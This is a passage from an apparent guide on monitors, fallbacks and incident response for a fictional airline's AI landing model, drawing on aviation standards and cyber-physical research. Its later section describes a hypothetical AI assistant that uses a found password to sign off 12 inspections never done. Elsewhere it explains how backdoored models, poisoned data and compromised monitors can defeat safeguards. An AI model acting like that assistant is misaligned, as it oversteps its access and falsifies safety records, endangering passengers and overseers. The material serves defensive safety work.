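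The standard allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again. This makes sense after a temporary glitch, but an altered model could behave well until it regains control and then misbehave again closer to the ground. ASTM recognises that reactivation may not be desirable. If the fictional airline suspected a compromise, it would want the switch to lock the model out until after landing.

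A person can be either the untrusted part of the system or the fallback. In ASTM's example of a ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force has on its F-16s, the pilot is the untrusted part, and an autopilot pulls the aircraft up when impact is imminent. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that learns in flight and is itself the untrusted part. Its first fallback is a recovery function, and its second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

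ASTM wrote F3269 mainly for unmanned aircraft but also envisaged uses on crewed ones. Getting a monitor approved under the standard can still be expensive. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing staff and helped draft the 2021 edition, explain that the monitor and the backup need the same level of assurance as the task they protect. If a wrong landing command could cause a crash, the parts that guard against it have to meet the most demanding level.

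### The timing condition

ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. A fallback is fast enough if

detection time + decision time + switching time + settling time < time to hazard

Settling time runs from the switch until the fallback has effective control. Every second before the alarm counts against the fallback.

At 600 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute (rounded from the earlier 740), the fictional aircraft would reach the ground in about 51 seconds (600 ÷ 700 × 60). The time to hazard is shorter because the fallback is a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away, and an aircraft keeps sinking briefly after its engines reach full power. If the aircraft must still be at 100 feet when its engines reach full power, the time to hazard for a model that starts to misbehave at 600 feet is the 43 seconds it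 takes to descend the 500 feet between.

Suppose also that pilots without an automatic monitor take 8 seconds to notice the problem, 3 to decide what to do, and 1 to disconnect the model and call for power. The engines take another 5 seconds to respond, for a total of 17. A monitor that can start the go-around by itself might detect the problem and switch to the fallback within 1 second, which would cut the total to 6 seconds with the same engines. All these figures are invented, and a real design would need measured ones.

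| Start of the wrong behaviour | Time to hazard | Crew alone (17 s) | Automatic monitor (6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 600 feet, normal descent | 43 s | 26 s to spare | 37 s to spare |
| At 600 feet, descent doubles to 1,400 feet a minute | 17 s | Nothing to spare | 11 s to spare |
| At 200 feet, normal descent | 9 s | 8 s too late | 3 s to spare |

(The middle row assumes that the aircraft needs 200 feet in hand, because a steeper descent takes more height to stop.)

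An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses nearly 12 feet each second. On these figures, the crew alone can deal with misbehaviour if it begins above about 300 feet, and the monitor can if it begins above about 170 feet. Below about 170 feet, neither is fast enough. A landing function has to work all the way to the runway, so a go-around can't be its only protection.

For aircraft flying at the lowest altitudes, the airline and the design approval holder therefore have to decide long before the flight at what point the fallback should take over, and build that decision into the monitor and the crew's procedures.

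Detection time is the least predictable term in the sum. If a model suddenly dives the aircraft, the fault is obvious at once, but if it moves the aiming point slowly sideways, the error may stay within the threshold for most of the approach. A tighter threshold would catch the error sooner but would also cause more needless go-arounds, which carry some risk and teach crews to distrust the alarm. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification but doesn't give a figure.

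### Calculating how long an attacker needs

The airline's 43 seconds rests on a guess about how the model would misbehave. Research on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, offers a stricter method, which is to assume that the attacker can send any command the equipment is able to carry out. Heavy objects and warm rooms take time to change, so even such an attacker can't do damage instantly. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, based a defence on that delay. Abdi and colleagues' 2017 paper describes the procedure:

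1. The control computer restarts and reloads its software from read-only storage, with its network and debugging connections off.
2. A backup controller steadies the equipment. Meanwhile a program calculates the safety window, which is how long the equipment would stay recoverable if an attacker took over completely.
3. The program sends a restart time to a separate hardware timer. The timer accepts one setting per restart, so an attacker can't cancel it later.
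4. The connections and the main controller come back on and run until the timer forces the next restart.

If the safety window is λ and a restart takes *T*, the restart has to begin within λ − *T*. If the equipment is so close to danger that no time remains, the backup stays in control until it has moved the equipment further away.

*Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi et al., 2019) applied this to a laboratory helicopter on a stand and a simulated warehouse heating system. The paper compared full restarts with a faster alternative, in which the backup runs in a protected part of the same processor and can take over without a restart.

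| | Helicopter rig | Simulated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (about 1 h 44 min) |
| Time to restart | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Time to switch to the protected part | under 0.000012 s | under 0.000012 s |
| Share of time the main controller can run, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| The same share, with the protected part | 85.1% | 99.9% |

Even from its most favourable position the helicopter has to restart after 0.84 seconds at most. Switching time matters greatly for the helicopter and hardly at all for the warehouse. (The 2017 paper gives 64.3% for the helicopter with restarts, because it uses an average weighted towards the states in which the rig is expected to spend most of its time.)

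Abdi and colleagues also attacked the rig. They killed the main controller, fed it false sensor values and, in the worst case, switched off the helicopter's fans as soon as the connections came back on. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but under the worst attack it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering and made no progress towards its target. Unlike a rig on a stand, an aircraft in that state would be using up its fuel.

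The guarantee assumes that the stored software is clean, the sensor readings are correct and nobody can tamper with the timer. Release 4.2 would break the first assumption, because a restart would reload the altered file. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) that earlier restart-based protection cannot stop an attacker whose changes to the operating system or application code survive a reboot. They propose a secure start-up mechanism to restore such systems. This might not be enough in the fictional case, because a start-up check that relies on the supplier's signature would accept the altered file.

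### Recovering when the sensors are lying

A go-around and a restart both rely on the fallback having the vehicle's correct position. If an attacker has falsified the sensor data, the fallback may start from the wrong position. In 2020 Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, complained that research had concentrated on detecting attacks, with little work on how to respond to them. They cite a review of 32 surveys of the field, only 8 of which described any response to a detected attack.

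Their method has four components. A checkpointer records recent sensor data and commands. When the alarm sounds, an estimator discards the data that may be false and works forward from the last trustworthy state, using the commands the controller has sent since. A deadline calculator finds the earliest time the system could become unsafe. A recovery controller computes commands that return the system to normal before the deadline and keep it out of unsafe states on the way. If the attack starts at *t*₀, the alarm comes after a delay *t*ₐ and the deadline is *t*d after the alarm, then recovery has to finish before *t*₀ + *t*ₐ + *t*d.

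The detection delay therefore uses up time and makes the estimated position less accurate. If the estimated speed of an aircraft may be wrong by 3 metres a second, a position projected over a four-second delay may be wrong by 12 metres, a large error near a runway. The estimator also needs the attack's start time. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, stresses that recovery depends on identifying which components the attacker has corrupted and since when, while most detectors report only that an attack is under way. The time of the alarm is a poor substitute for the start time, because the data just before the alarm may already be false.

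Zhang and colleagues compared their method with earlier work on five system models and three types of sensor attack, in which the attacker altered, delayed or replayed the data. They guarantee the result only if recovery starts as soon as the alarm sounds, the estimate of when the attack began is good, and a simplified linear model stays within a known error of the real system. They do not guarantee that a recovery path always exists. The group later tried other control methods, including one in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues), and addressed random disturbances in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues). According to the abstract of a talk at Chalmers, a Swedish university, the earlier guarantees may not hold if disturbances such as gusts have no fixed upper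 limit, and the best a controller can then do is maximise the probability of recovering in time.

Computing a vehicle's state from partly falsified sensors is slow because the usual method has to consider many combinations of sensors that might be correct. With ten sensors, of which any four may be false, there are 210 combinations. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that work by calculating a safe command directly from past data, without first working out the full state. The resulting command is more cautious, since it has to be safe for a wider range of possible states. The method was evaluated through numerical comparison, not on a flying vehicle.

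When systems are connected, one subsystem that fails to recover can also push the whole system past a safe limit. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker compromises three subsystems at once. Two have a recovery time of 0.0116 seconds, and the third has a recovery time of 0.140 seconds. The third fails to recover, and the average temperature of the whole system falls below its safe limit. An airline that times the landing model's fallback should therefore include the slowest system the fallback depends on, which may be the autopilot or the engines.

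A fallback's recovery path matters as well as its speed. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) is about finding recovery paths that avoid both unsafe states and states in which the attacker could interfere again. For example, if an attack on a camera-based landing also sends out false satellite signals, a fallback that relies on satellite navigation would be a poor choice. An airline could reuse the method of calculation in these papers but not the limits, because each number is specific to a particular rig or model.

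### What defeats a fallback

The timing condition assumes that the fallback works when it is needed. Suppose that the landing model and its fallback each fail on one approach in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one approach in 100 million. If one in a hundred of the fallback's failures has a cause that also disables the model, they fail together on about one approach in a million, 100 times as often. Engineers call this common-cause failure. An attacker makes it much more likely, because a shared component is the obvious target. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about older fault-detection systems, which assume that failures are independent and not malicious. Researchers have bypassed such systems in power grids and chemical processes.

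Shared sensors are probably the easiest weakness to overlook. If the landing model and the monitor use the same camera, the misleading pattern painted beside the runway can fool both. Adding a second copy of the model doesn't help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components, and that this is why different algorithms or types of sensor are used. Two models trained on the same tampered data may well react to the same trigger. Even a human fallback can share a weakness with the camera, since neither can see through fog.

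The same applies to computers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protected only against faults in the main controller. An attacker who gets from the landing model into the computer that runs the monitor can switch off the protection. *S3A* (2012), an early use of Simplex against malware, therefore puts the backup and the decision module on a separate chip. It also argues for this separation when the main controller is trusted, citing Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed an industrial controller.

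Putting the monitor on a separate chip doesn't help if the same update system serves both chips. If the server that signed release 4.2 also signs the monitor's software, the airline has to treat the monitor as suspect from 14:00 too.

A compromised monitor may never switch to the fallback, which leaves the altered model in control. Or it may switch when nothing is wrong, letting the attacker force a go-around at 150 feet, or several in a row, without altering the landing model. The pilots need an override that doesn't pass through the monitor.

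*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) describes a design called BFT++, in which a backup controller receives its inputs later than the main controllers do. The main controllers differ in their software or memory layout, so a malicious input is likely to crash them. When one crashes, the system clears the delayed inputs before they reach the backup, which then restores the other controllers. The design suits attacks that cause a crash, but an altered landing model might not cause one, and then the recovery would not be triggered.

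Pilots have a different weakness as a fallback, because they lose skills they don't use. The better the landing model works, the fewer landings its pilots fly by hand. ASTM remarks that a pilot's licence is evidence of a kind, but that it doesn't fully address the ways human performance can fail. In the worked example, a pilot who has become 5 seconds slower to notice a problem can deal with misbehaviour only if it begins above about 360 feet, instead of 300. A review of the technical records wouldn't reveal this loss, because the aircraft and its software haven't changed.

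### Evidence that a fallback is independent and current

No single team at the fictional airline can show that a fallback is sound. The design approval holder knows which components share a computer, but not when each pilot last landed by hand.

| What the airline needs to know | Useful evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model, monitor and fallback share anything | A map of every sensor, processor, power supply, data link and signing key that each one uses | Design approval holder, with the AI supplier |
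| Whether the fallback works after a compromise | Tests in which engineers take control of the model's computer and try to reach the monitor | Design approval holder and security testers |
| Whether it is fast enough | The slowest measured time for each term in the timing condition, by height and descent rate | Design approval holder and flight operations |
| Whether the approved version is installed | Software records checked against the aircraft, with the date of the last test | Continuing airworthiness manager |
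| Whether the crew can take over | Times from unannounced failures in a simulator, and recent landings by hand | Flight training and operations |
| Whether it is available today | Weather, fuel and the state of the landing aids at the destination | Operations controller and captain |

Different part numbers don't prove that the fallback is independent of the model, because both parts may contain the same software library or use the same map of the runway. Unplugging the model shows that the fallback can start, but not that it will take over from a compromised model that is still running and sending plausible data. To test that, the engineers should leave the model connected and make it send wrong data, first with obvious errors and then with errors just inside the monitor's threshold. The airline can run this test in a simulator without risk to an aircraft.

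Evidence also goes out of date at different rates. The map of shared components stays valid until somebody changes the design, including the design of the update system, while a pilot's recent practice fades over months. For the two aircraft heading to the airport without an instrument landing system, the fallback may be a diversion, which is possible only while they have enough fuel. If each can hold for 25 minutes before it has to leave for the other airport, the operations controller has a 25-minute deadline, even if the airline tested everything else recently.

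## Telling an attack from a fault, drift or an AI agent exceeding its authority

A go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, protects the aircraft whatever caused its landing model's error. The cause matters afterwards, when people on the ground have to decide whether the next aircraft may use the same model. An attack, a loose camera and fresh paint beside the runway can all produce the same error. Staff begin with triage, in which they work out how serious and urgent the event is and who has to act.

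In the fictional case, the supplier's warning points to an attack from the start. Most events come without such a warning, so in this variation the supplier has sent nothing. At 10:00 on the Monday, a captain reports that the landing model was steering six metres left of the runway's centreline at 300 feet. The captain disconnected the model and landed by hand. The aircraft carries release 4.2. The sky was clear and the sun was low.

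### Four questions for both teams

Under Part-IS, EASA expects staff to assess what a warning could mean for safety "in collaboration with appropriate personnel", so the security team shouldn't determine the cause alone. The fictional airline could organise that work around four questions.

| Question | Who answers | Answer at 10:15 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people or instruments observe? | The crew, maintenance and the security operations centre | Guidance six metres left at 300 feet, no alarm from the monitor, nothing unusual on the airline's network |
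| Which functions can it affect? | Continuing airworthiness manager | The landing model on 26 aircraft, and the monitor if it uses the same camera |
| What is the worst credible effect? | Safety manager, with flight operations | An aircraft runs off the side of the runway |
| How soon could that happen? | Operations controller | At 10:27, when the next aircraft with the model lands |

The first report should describe the event without naming a cause. A report labelled "camera fault" goes to the avionics workshop, and the security team may never see it. The label "suspected hack" can be just as misleading. EASA notes that the person reporting an occurrence may be unable to tell what kind it was, and that forensic analysis is sometimes the only way to find out.

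The two teams also use different words for something that could happen but hasn't. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), guidance for aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports, explains that security staff call it a "vulnerability" and safety staff call it a "hazard", while both use "incident" for something that has happened.

The same guidance lists four ways a security problem can lead to harm, and the safety manager can use them as prompts for the third question. The problem can act as a safety threat itself, weaken a safety barrier, directly trigger a hazard the organisation already knows about, or create a new one. Weakened barriers are easy to miss. If an attacker disables the monitor and leaves the landing model alone, every landing looks normal until the model makes an ordinary mistake.

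How soon an incident could cause harm depends partly on where the affected component sits in the functional chain. A component at the end of the chain, such as the landing model, can affect safety immediately. Effects that start further upstream take time to spread. EASA gives a compromised development environment as an example of an incident with a delayed effect.

### Responding to the effect before the cause is known

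The safety response should start from the worst credible effect and the time available, before anyone has found the cause. At 10:15 the operations controller can tell the crew due at 10:27 to land without the model, which is the right instruction whether the camera is loose or someone has altered the file.

EASA's guidance supports the rule, although it doesn't use those words. Organisations should plan containment around the potential worst-case effect, and their response time should match the impact on safety. They may take emergency measures on the best information available, before they fully understand the situation. If such a measure increases the remaining risk, somebody at the right level has to accept the increase and how long it will last, and the organisation has to document both.

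The worst credible effect depends on the cause, since a loose camera affects one aircraft but an altered release affects 26. Staff can assess the effect under every cause that is still possible, respond to the worst credible one, and relax the response as checks rule causes out. If they did this without limit, they would treat every loose camera as a fleet-wide attack, and after a few months nobody would take the procedure seriously. The approach works best when the first step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as landing by hand in clear weather. A more disruptive step, such as withdrawing the model from the whole fleet for a week, needs better evidence about the cause unless the danger is immediate.

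### The two baselines in Part-IS

Under point IS.I.OR.220(a) of Part-IS, organisations must be able to identify deviations from "predetermined functional performance baselines" and trigger warnings. In its guidance, EASA distinguishes the functional baseline, which is how the system normally does its job, from the security baseline, which is how its security controls normally operate. For the landing model, the functional baseline might be that its centreline stays within two metres of the instrument landing system's, and the security baseline might be that a model file changes only under an open work order, with a valid signature.

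At the fictional airline, flight operations and maintenance would notice a departure from the functional baseline, and the security operations centre would notice a departure from the security baseline. Suppose somebody loaded a file at 03:00 without a work order. The security analyst may attribute this to late paperwork, and the maintenance engineer may attribute the captain's report to the sun. The two events look much worse when they appear on a single timeline. EASA asks organisations to consider such correlations between independent events.

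EASA also counts the discovery of an exploitable vulnerability as an information security event. In the original case, the supplier's message at 14:00 would therefore start the process before any aircraft had shown a deviation.

The rule isn't specific to learned models. A functional baseline is harder to set for a learned model than for a pump, because the model's accuracy varies with light, weather and runway. EASA amended the guidance for airlines in 2025, so an airline should check these points against the December 2025 revision.

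In its separate guidance on reporting, EASA warns that assumptions of independence that hold for chance events may fail when someone acts deliberately. An organisation should therefore consider the combined effect of an incident that involves several systems. For example, the low odds calculated earlier for the landing model and its fallback failing together don't apply if an attacker has got into the equipment that loads software onto both. Staff working out which functions an event can affect should also ask what else the same person or equipment could have reached.

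### TRITON

In June 2017 a safety controller, which stops a process when conditions become dangerous, shut down part of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. Intruders had put malware into the controller, and it had accidentally caused the shutdown. The refinery's engineers treated the shutdown as a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). The intruders kept their access for another two months.

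In August the malware shut the plant down again, for ten days, costing an estimated $938,000 in revenue. The attack caused no physical damage, although analysts at the security company Dragos believe it could have killed people. E&E News, which covers the energy industry, reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted in the August shutdown, while Idaho National Laboratory reports six.

After the June shutdown, the supplier's specialists tested the controller on site and then took it to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. After the August shutdown, engineers searched more widely and discovered suspicious traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Analysts regard the June shutdown as a missed opportunity to detect the attack.

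Both times, the safety equipment correctly responded to the effect without anyone knowing the cause. The mistake came afterwards, when people examined one device, settled on a cause and restarted the plant. A test that finds nothing wrong with a device is evidence against a mechanical fault, so they should have kept considering the other explanations. The division of work may have contributed. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, engineering teams rather than security teams usually look after such controllers.

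The June decision was probably more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown, 14 of them relatively easy to notice, and estimated that the plant could have understood and responded to the attack in under ten days. But its analysts worked from public reports and already knew that an attack had occurred. The engineers had seen only one odd shutdown, in an industry where equipment faults are common and attacks on safety controllers were almost unheard of.

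### How likely an alarm is to mean an attack

The engineers' position can be put into numbers. Let *a* be the share of landings on which an attacker is interfering, *t* the chance that the monitor raises an alarm on such a landing, and *f* the chance that it raises one on any other landing. The probability that an alarm means an attack is

(*a* × *t*) ÷ (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose that an attacker interferes with one landing in 100,000, that the monitor catches 95% of those, and that it raises a false alarm on one ordinary landing in 1,000. (All these rates are invented.) In 100,000 landings, the monitor will raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.95 true ones, so slightly less than 1% of alarms will indicate an attack. Detecting every attack would hardly change this. Cutting false alarms to one landing in 10,000 would raise the figure to about 9%.

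New evidence can change the answer completely. A statistical model in Idaho National Laboratory's study updates the likelihood of malicious activity as each new sign appears, and the same calculation can be done by hand. Suppose that after the supplier's warning at 14:00, the airline thinks there is a one in ten chance that release 4.2 is an altered file.

| What happens after the warning | Chance that the file is altered |
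|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One alarm, if an altered file would misbehave on every landing | 99% |
| One alarm, if it would misbehave on one landing in 100 | 54% |
| 50 landings without an alarm, if it would misbehave on one landing in 100 | 6% |

The last row shows that a run of normal landings provides little reassurance. Fifty of them reduce the chance only from 10% to 6%, and even that assumes the trigger occurs at random. If the attacker chose a trigger that occurs only in fog, fifty landings in sunshine provide no evidence either way.

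These percentages shouldn't decide what the crew does. A pilot who gets an alarm at 300 feet should go around whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 99%. There is no time to find out whether the alarm is false, and a needless go-around is usually much less dangerous than following wrong guidance to the ground. The percentages are more useful for deciding how much to investigate and what to do about the other aircraft. At 1%, an analyst might spend 15 minutes checking the file and the loading records. At 54%, the airline should treat every aircraft with the release as affected.

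An airline is unlikely to have a good estimate of *a* because attacks of this kind are so rare. Attackers can also change the other rates. An attacker who sets off false alarms for a month teaches the staff to ignore them, and one who waits for a week of camera trouble can have the attack mistaken for another fault. A second alarm from the same camera adds little to the first, because alarms are separate evidence only if they have separate sources.

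### Signs of each cause, and what the checks miss

Data drift is a change in the live inputs that makes them less like the model's training data. A new season, different runway lights or a new type of camera can cause it. The table compares drift with the other likely causes of a wrong answer from a landing model.

| Cause | Signs that point to it | What can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Errors begin after a software load and affect every aircraft with that copy | A hidden trigger, so that errors are rare |
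| Poisoned training data | The file is exactly what the supplier released, but certain scenes produce errors | The same poisoned data went into earlier releases |
| Spoofed inputs | Errors at one place and time, whatever the release; other sensors disagree | The attacker fools several sensors at once |
| Data drift | Errors grow slowly or follow the season, the light or a change at the airport | A sudden change, such as new paint, looks like spoofing |
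| Hardware fault | One aircraft only; the error follows the part when engineers move it | A bad batch of parts affects many aircraft |

Engineers should copy the model file and the recordings before reloading anything, because a reload may destroy evidence of the cause.

Engineers can compute the file's cryptographic hash, the fingerprint described earlier, from the copy on the aircraft and compare it with a reference value. A mismatch means that the file differs from the reference, whether because of an attack, a damaged memory chip or someone loading the wrong version. A match rules out a substitution made after the reference was computed, but it can't detect poisoned training data, spoofed inputs or drift, because none of these changes the released file. A match also can't reveal that an attacker altered the file before the supplier computed the reference. The reference should therefore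 come from records kept apart from the signing server. Engineers should read the file with their own trusted equipment, since a compromised computer can report the expected hash even if the file has been altered.

Replay means feeding the recorded camera images to a trusted copy of the same release on the ground. If the trusted copy gives a different answer from the one recorded in flight, the likely causes are an altered file or a fault in the aircraft's computer. If it gives the same wrong answer, the engineers should check the release itself and the images, which may be wrong because of spoofing, drift or a loose camera. Replay can miss a trigger that depends on something nobody recorded, such as the date. It also needs the original images, because compression may remove the detail that misled the model. Differences between processors can change the output slightly, so the airline has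 to decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

Fleet comparison sorts the recordings by aircraft, release, airport and time. If only one aircraft has the error, a hardware fault is likely. If every aircraft with the same release or at the same runway has it, that release or runway is suspect. But an attack on a single aircraft looks like a hardware fault, and if every aircraft has the error at every airport, there is nothing to compare against. A small airline may also have too few landings at one airport to show a pattern.

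Suppose the checks on the captain's report show by 13:00 that the hash matches the reference and that the replay reproduces the six-metre error. Three other aircraft landed on the same runway before 09:00 with no error. Two more landed between 09:30 and 10:00, and both recordings show the same error, although one of those aircraft still has an earlier release. A loose camera and a substituted file now seem unlikely. The remaining possible causes are something at the runway and training data that both releases share.

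The operations controller telephones the airport and learns that a contractor with a permit painted white markings to the left of the runway at 09:10. The markings probably explain the shift in guidance, and no security tool found them. An intruder using the same paint would have produced identical results in all three checks, so the controller has to rely on the work permit to tell this ordinary change from an attack. The supplier still needs to know, because an attacker could copy an accidental pattern that moves the guidance six metres.

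### AI agents with no attacker behind them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps. In 2026, cases became public in which agents exceeded their authority without an outside attacker directing them. At an airline, a maintenance or planning assistant could do this, though the landing model could not.

Suppose the fictional airline lets an AI assistant draft maintenance work orders but not approve them. An engineer asks it to clear a backlog before the weekend. The assistant finds the password for an approval account in a shared folder and uses it to sign off 12 inspections nobody has done.

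A team that asks only whether this was an attack or a fault will struggle, because no component is broken and there is no malware or intruder to find. Compared with the functional baseline, the system may look better than usual because the backlog has shrunk. A check against the security baseline may show the approval account in use from an unusual server. That looks like a stolen password, so analysts could spend the weekend searching for an intruder who doesn't exist.

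To recognise that an AI agent has exceeded its authority, staff need to know its instructions, its permissions and what it did. Part-IS doesn't list this information as a baseline, so an airline would have to add it to the two baselines that EASA describes. To do so, the airline would need a log that the agent can't edit, and an owner for each agent who can explain its task at short notice.

The safety response still starts from the effect, so the operations controller holds the aircraft covered by the 12 inspections before anybody knows why the assistant approved them. The security team suspends the assistant's permissions instead of only changing the stolen password, because the assistant may find another route to the same goal. The team also checks every other copy of the assistant with similar instructions, since copies may behave the same way without any connection between them for an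 investigator to trace.

Investigators shouldn't rule out an attacker too early. Someone may have planted an instruction in a document that the assistant read, so they need to keep everything it had access to. Replay is less reliable here than for a landing model, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Proper behavior when investigators repeat the task therefore doesn't prove that the assistant wasn't at fault. The assistant's explanation of its actions isn't independent evidence either, because it comes from the system under suspicion.

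An airline's AI agents may also exceed their authority much more often than the airline is attacked, because the agents work there every day and an attacker has to choose that airline. If an assistant exceeds its authority on one task in 10,000 and handles 2,000 tasks a day, the airline can expect a case every five days on average. When an event involves an agent, overreach might therefore be a more likely explanation than an attack.

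People may disagree about how to classify the event under Part-IS. One category of reportable event in EASA's guidance covers occurrences that originate from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", and it is debatable whether an agent's action is intentional. Another category covers information security incidents with a potentially significant risk to aviation safety, and doesn't mention intent. Twelve inspections that were recorded but never done could well meet that description, so the triage team should record the event as a possible security incident even if it never finds an intruder.

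## Choosing a containment action and checking it for hazards

Holding the aircraft with the 12 missing inspections is an easy decision, since a parked aircraft endangers nobody while engineers do the work. Containment is harder when the action itself can hurt people, because the team has to weigh the harm it would prevent against the harm it might cause, often before anyone knows whether there is an attacker.

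### What Part-IS requires of a response measure

Under point IS.I.OR.210(a) of Part-IS, an organisation must develop measures against the unacceptable information security risks it has identified. Those measures "shall not introduce any new potential unacceptable risks to aviation safety". This requirement is legally binding. It allows a measure to add some risk, as most do, if the added risk stays within the limits the organisation accepts. EASA expects the organisation to review its risk assessment to check whether a measure has created an unacceptable risk or made an existing risk unacceptable.

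Point 210 deals with measures that an organisation plans in advance, while point IS.I.OR.220(b) covers the response itself. The response has to start from predefined resources and actions, contain the spread of the attack and control how the affected systems fail. EASA has published an acceptable means of compliance for this point, AMC1 IS.I.OR.220(b), which is a recognised way of meeting the rule, though an organisation may propose another. Under its paragraph (a)(5), if responders haven't yet fully verified that a measure has no additional immediate effects on safety, they should consider the immediate harm it could do when choosing the measure and its timing. They may therefore use a measure before fully verifying it.

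An organisation can do much of this verification before an incident by recording the phases of operation for which the safety manager has checked each measure. As a simple example, the fictional airline's pre-authorised card allows a warning to crews in cruise and rules out any contact below 1,000 feet.

EASA also wants a containment strategy for each category of asset, with criteria for deciding when an incident is contained. Under its guidance, an attack is contained once the organisation has identified the incident's boundaries and the threat is not spreading beyond them. As with the guidance on baselines, an airline should check this part against the December 2025 revision. The fictional airline might meet that definition on Monday by stopping its servers from sending out files, but 26 aircraft would still carry a landing model that may have been altered. The airline therefore needs a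 second criterion, such as that no aircraft relies on release 4.2 to land.

### Whether stopping a service makes people safer

EASA's guidance contrasts air traffic control with the loading of software onto aircraft. If an incident reduces air traffic control or makes it unreliable, flights become less safe because aircraft already in the air depend on it. If an attacker has compromised the software loading process, interrupting it preserves the existing level of safety because the aircraft keep the software they already have.

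The same contrast helps predict the effects of a containment action, since containment often reduces a service too. Switching off a compromised air traffic system removes protection that aircraft need at that moment, while stopping a compromised loading process mostly causes delay. A long delay can still become a hazard. If the next release corrects a dangerous fault, that fault stays in service until the release is loaded, so even a stop that is harmless at first needs a review date.

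For many AI functions, the effect of withdrawal depends on the phase of operation. Withdrawing the fictional airline's landing model has little effect in cruise, as with software loading, but serious effects at 600 feet, as with air traffic control. A security analyst can't learn this from an asset list that only labels the model "safety-critical", so the list should give the effect of losing the function in each phase.

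A containment action can also affect another organisation. Under EASA's guidance, companies that supply data to air traffic services should describe how a risk could affect the availability of the data, in enough detail for the air traffic provider to assess whether a delay would matter. Only that provider can accept or decline the remaining risk to its service. The same reasoning applies during an incident, when a data company that disconnects a compromised server may be making a safety decision on behalf of air traffic controllers.

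### Seven actions, in order of disruption

The table lists seven containment actions, from the one that usually disrupts operations least to the one that disrupts them most.

| Action | What it stops | What it removes | Hazard it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Nothing yet, but staff notice further changes sooner | Staff time and some computing capacity | The compromise continues, and active scanning may disturb control equipment |
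| Freeze updates | More altered files reaching vehicles | Repairs and safety fixes as well | A known fault stays in service, or a half-finished update leaves mismatched versions |
| Limit the AI function's authority | Large, fast or irreversible commands | Part of its ability to correct errors | The function is too weak to cope with a real disturbance |
| Replace an input | False data from one source | The accuracy of the original source | The substitute is less accurate, or the model has not learned to use it |
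| Switch to the fallback | The model's influence on control | The model's performance and any warnings only it gives | A sudden handover, or a fallback that shares the compromise |
| Cut a link | Remote access by the attacker, and further spread | Monitoring, warnings and remote control | People on both sides of the link lose information they need |
| Shut down | Everything the affected system does | The service, and any evidence held in memory | The vehicle stops or loses control in a dangerous place |

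The order can change with the phase and the design. Cutting a link barely affects a vehicle that can run without one, and switching to the fallback may be harmless on a parked aircraft. The team can combine actions, and it will often freeze updates alongside any others it takes. Some actions may not be available on a particular vehicle. If a landing model can only be on or off, an airline can't add a reduced setting during an incident, because that would change the approved design.

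A designer could limit the landing model's authority by capping how quickly it may turn the aircraft. The cap would stop an altered file from causing a violent manoeuvre, but it might also prevent the model from correcting for a strong gust. The equivalent for the maintenance assistant that signed off the inspections is to make its access to records read-only, although an engineer could still act on its bad advice.

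### Checking an action before taking it

*Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, a guest lecture at the Technical University of Darmstadt (Koelemij, 2026), describes how responders can make an incident at an industrial plant worse. They may isolate a network path that operators still use to see what the plant is doing, reboot a controller when the process has little margin, or silence alarms as a nuisance while operators still need them. Before isolating a system, staff should therefore find out which displays, controls, alarms and safeguards depend on it, and before rebooting one, whether the process can do without it at that moment.

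Suppose that at 14:05 an analyst at the fictional airline proposes cutting the data link between the ground servers and the fleet, so that no more model files can reach an aircraft. The check shows that the aircraft load models only on the ground, so cutting the link would not protect those in flight. It would also prevent the operations controller from warning the six crews in cruise, because the controller needs the same link to reach them. Stopping the file server would block the model files and leave the link available for the warning.

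NIST has a separate guide for computers that control physical equipment, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Like the transit guidance, it advises responders to understand and communicate how a shutdown or disconnection affects operations. It also notes that equipment can depend on office computers, so an incident on the office network can force a shutdown of machinery that the attacker never reached. Unlike NIST's general guide, it lists safety personnel and operations leaders among the people to include in a response plan. Its advice on mitigation doesn't rank the possible actions or explain how to choose between them.

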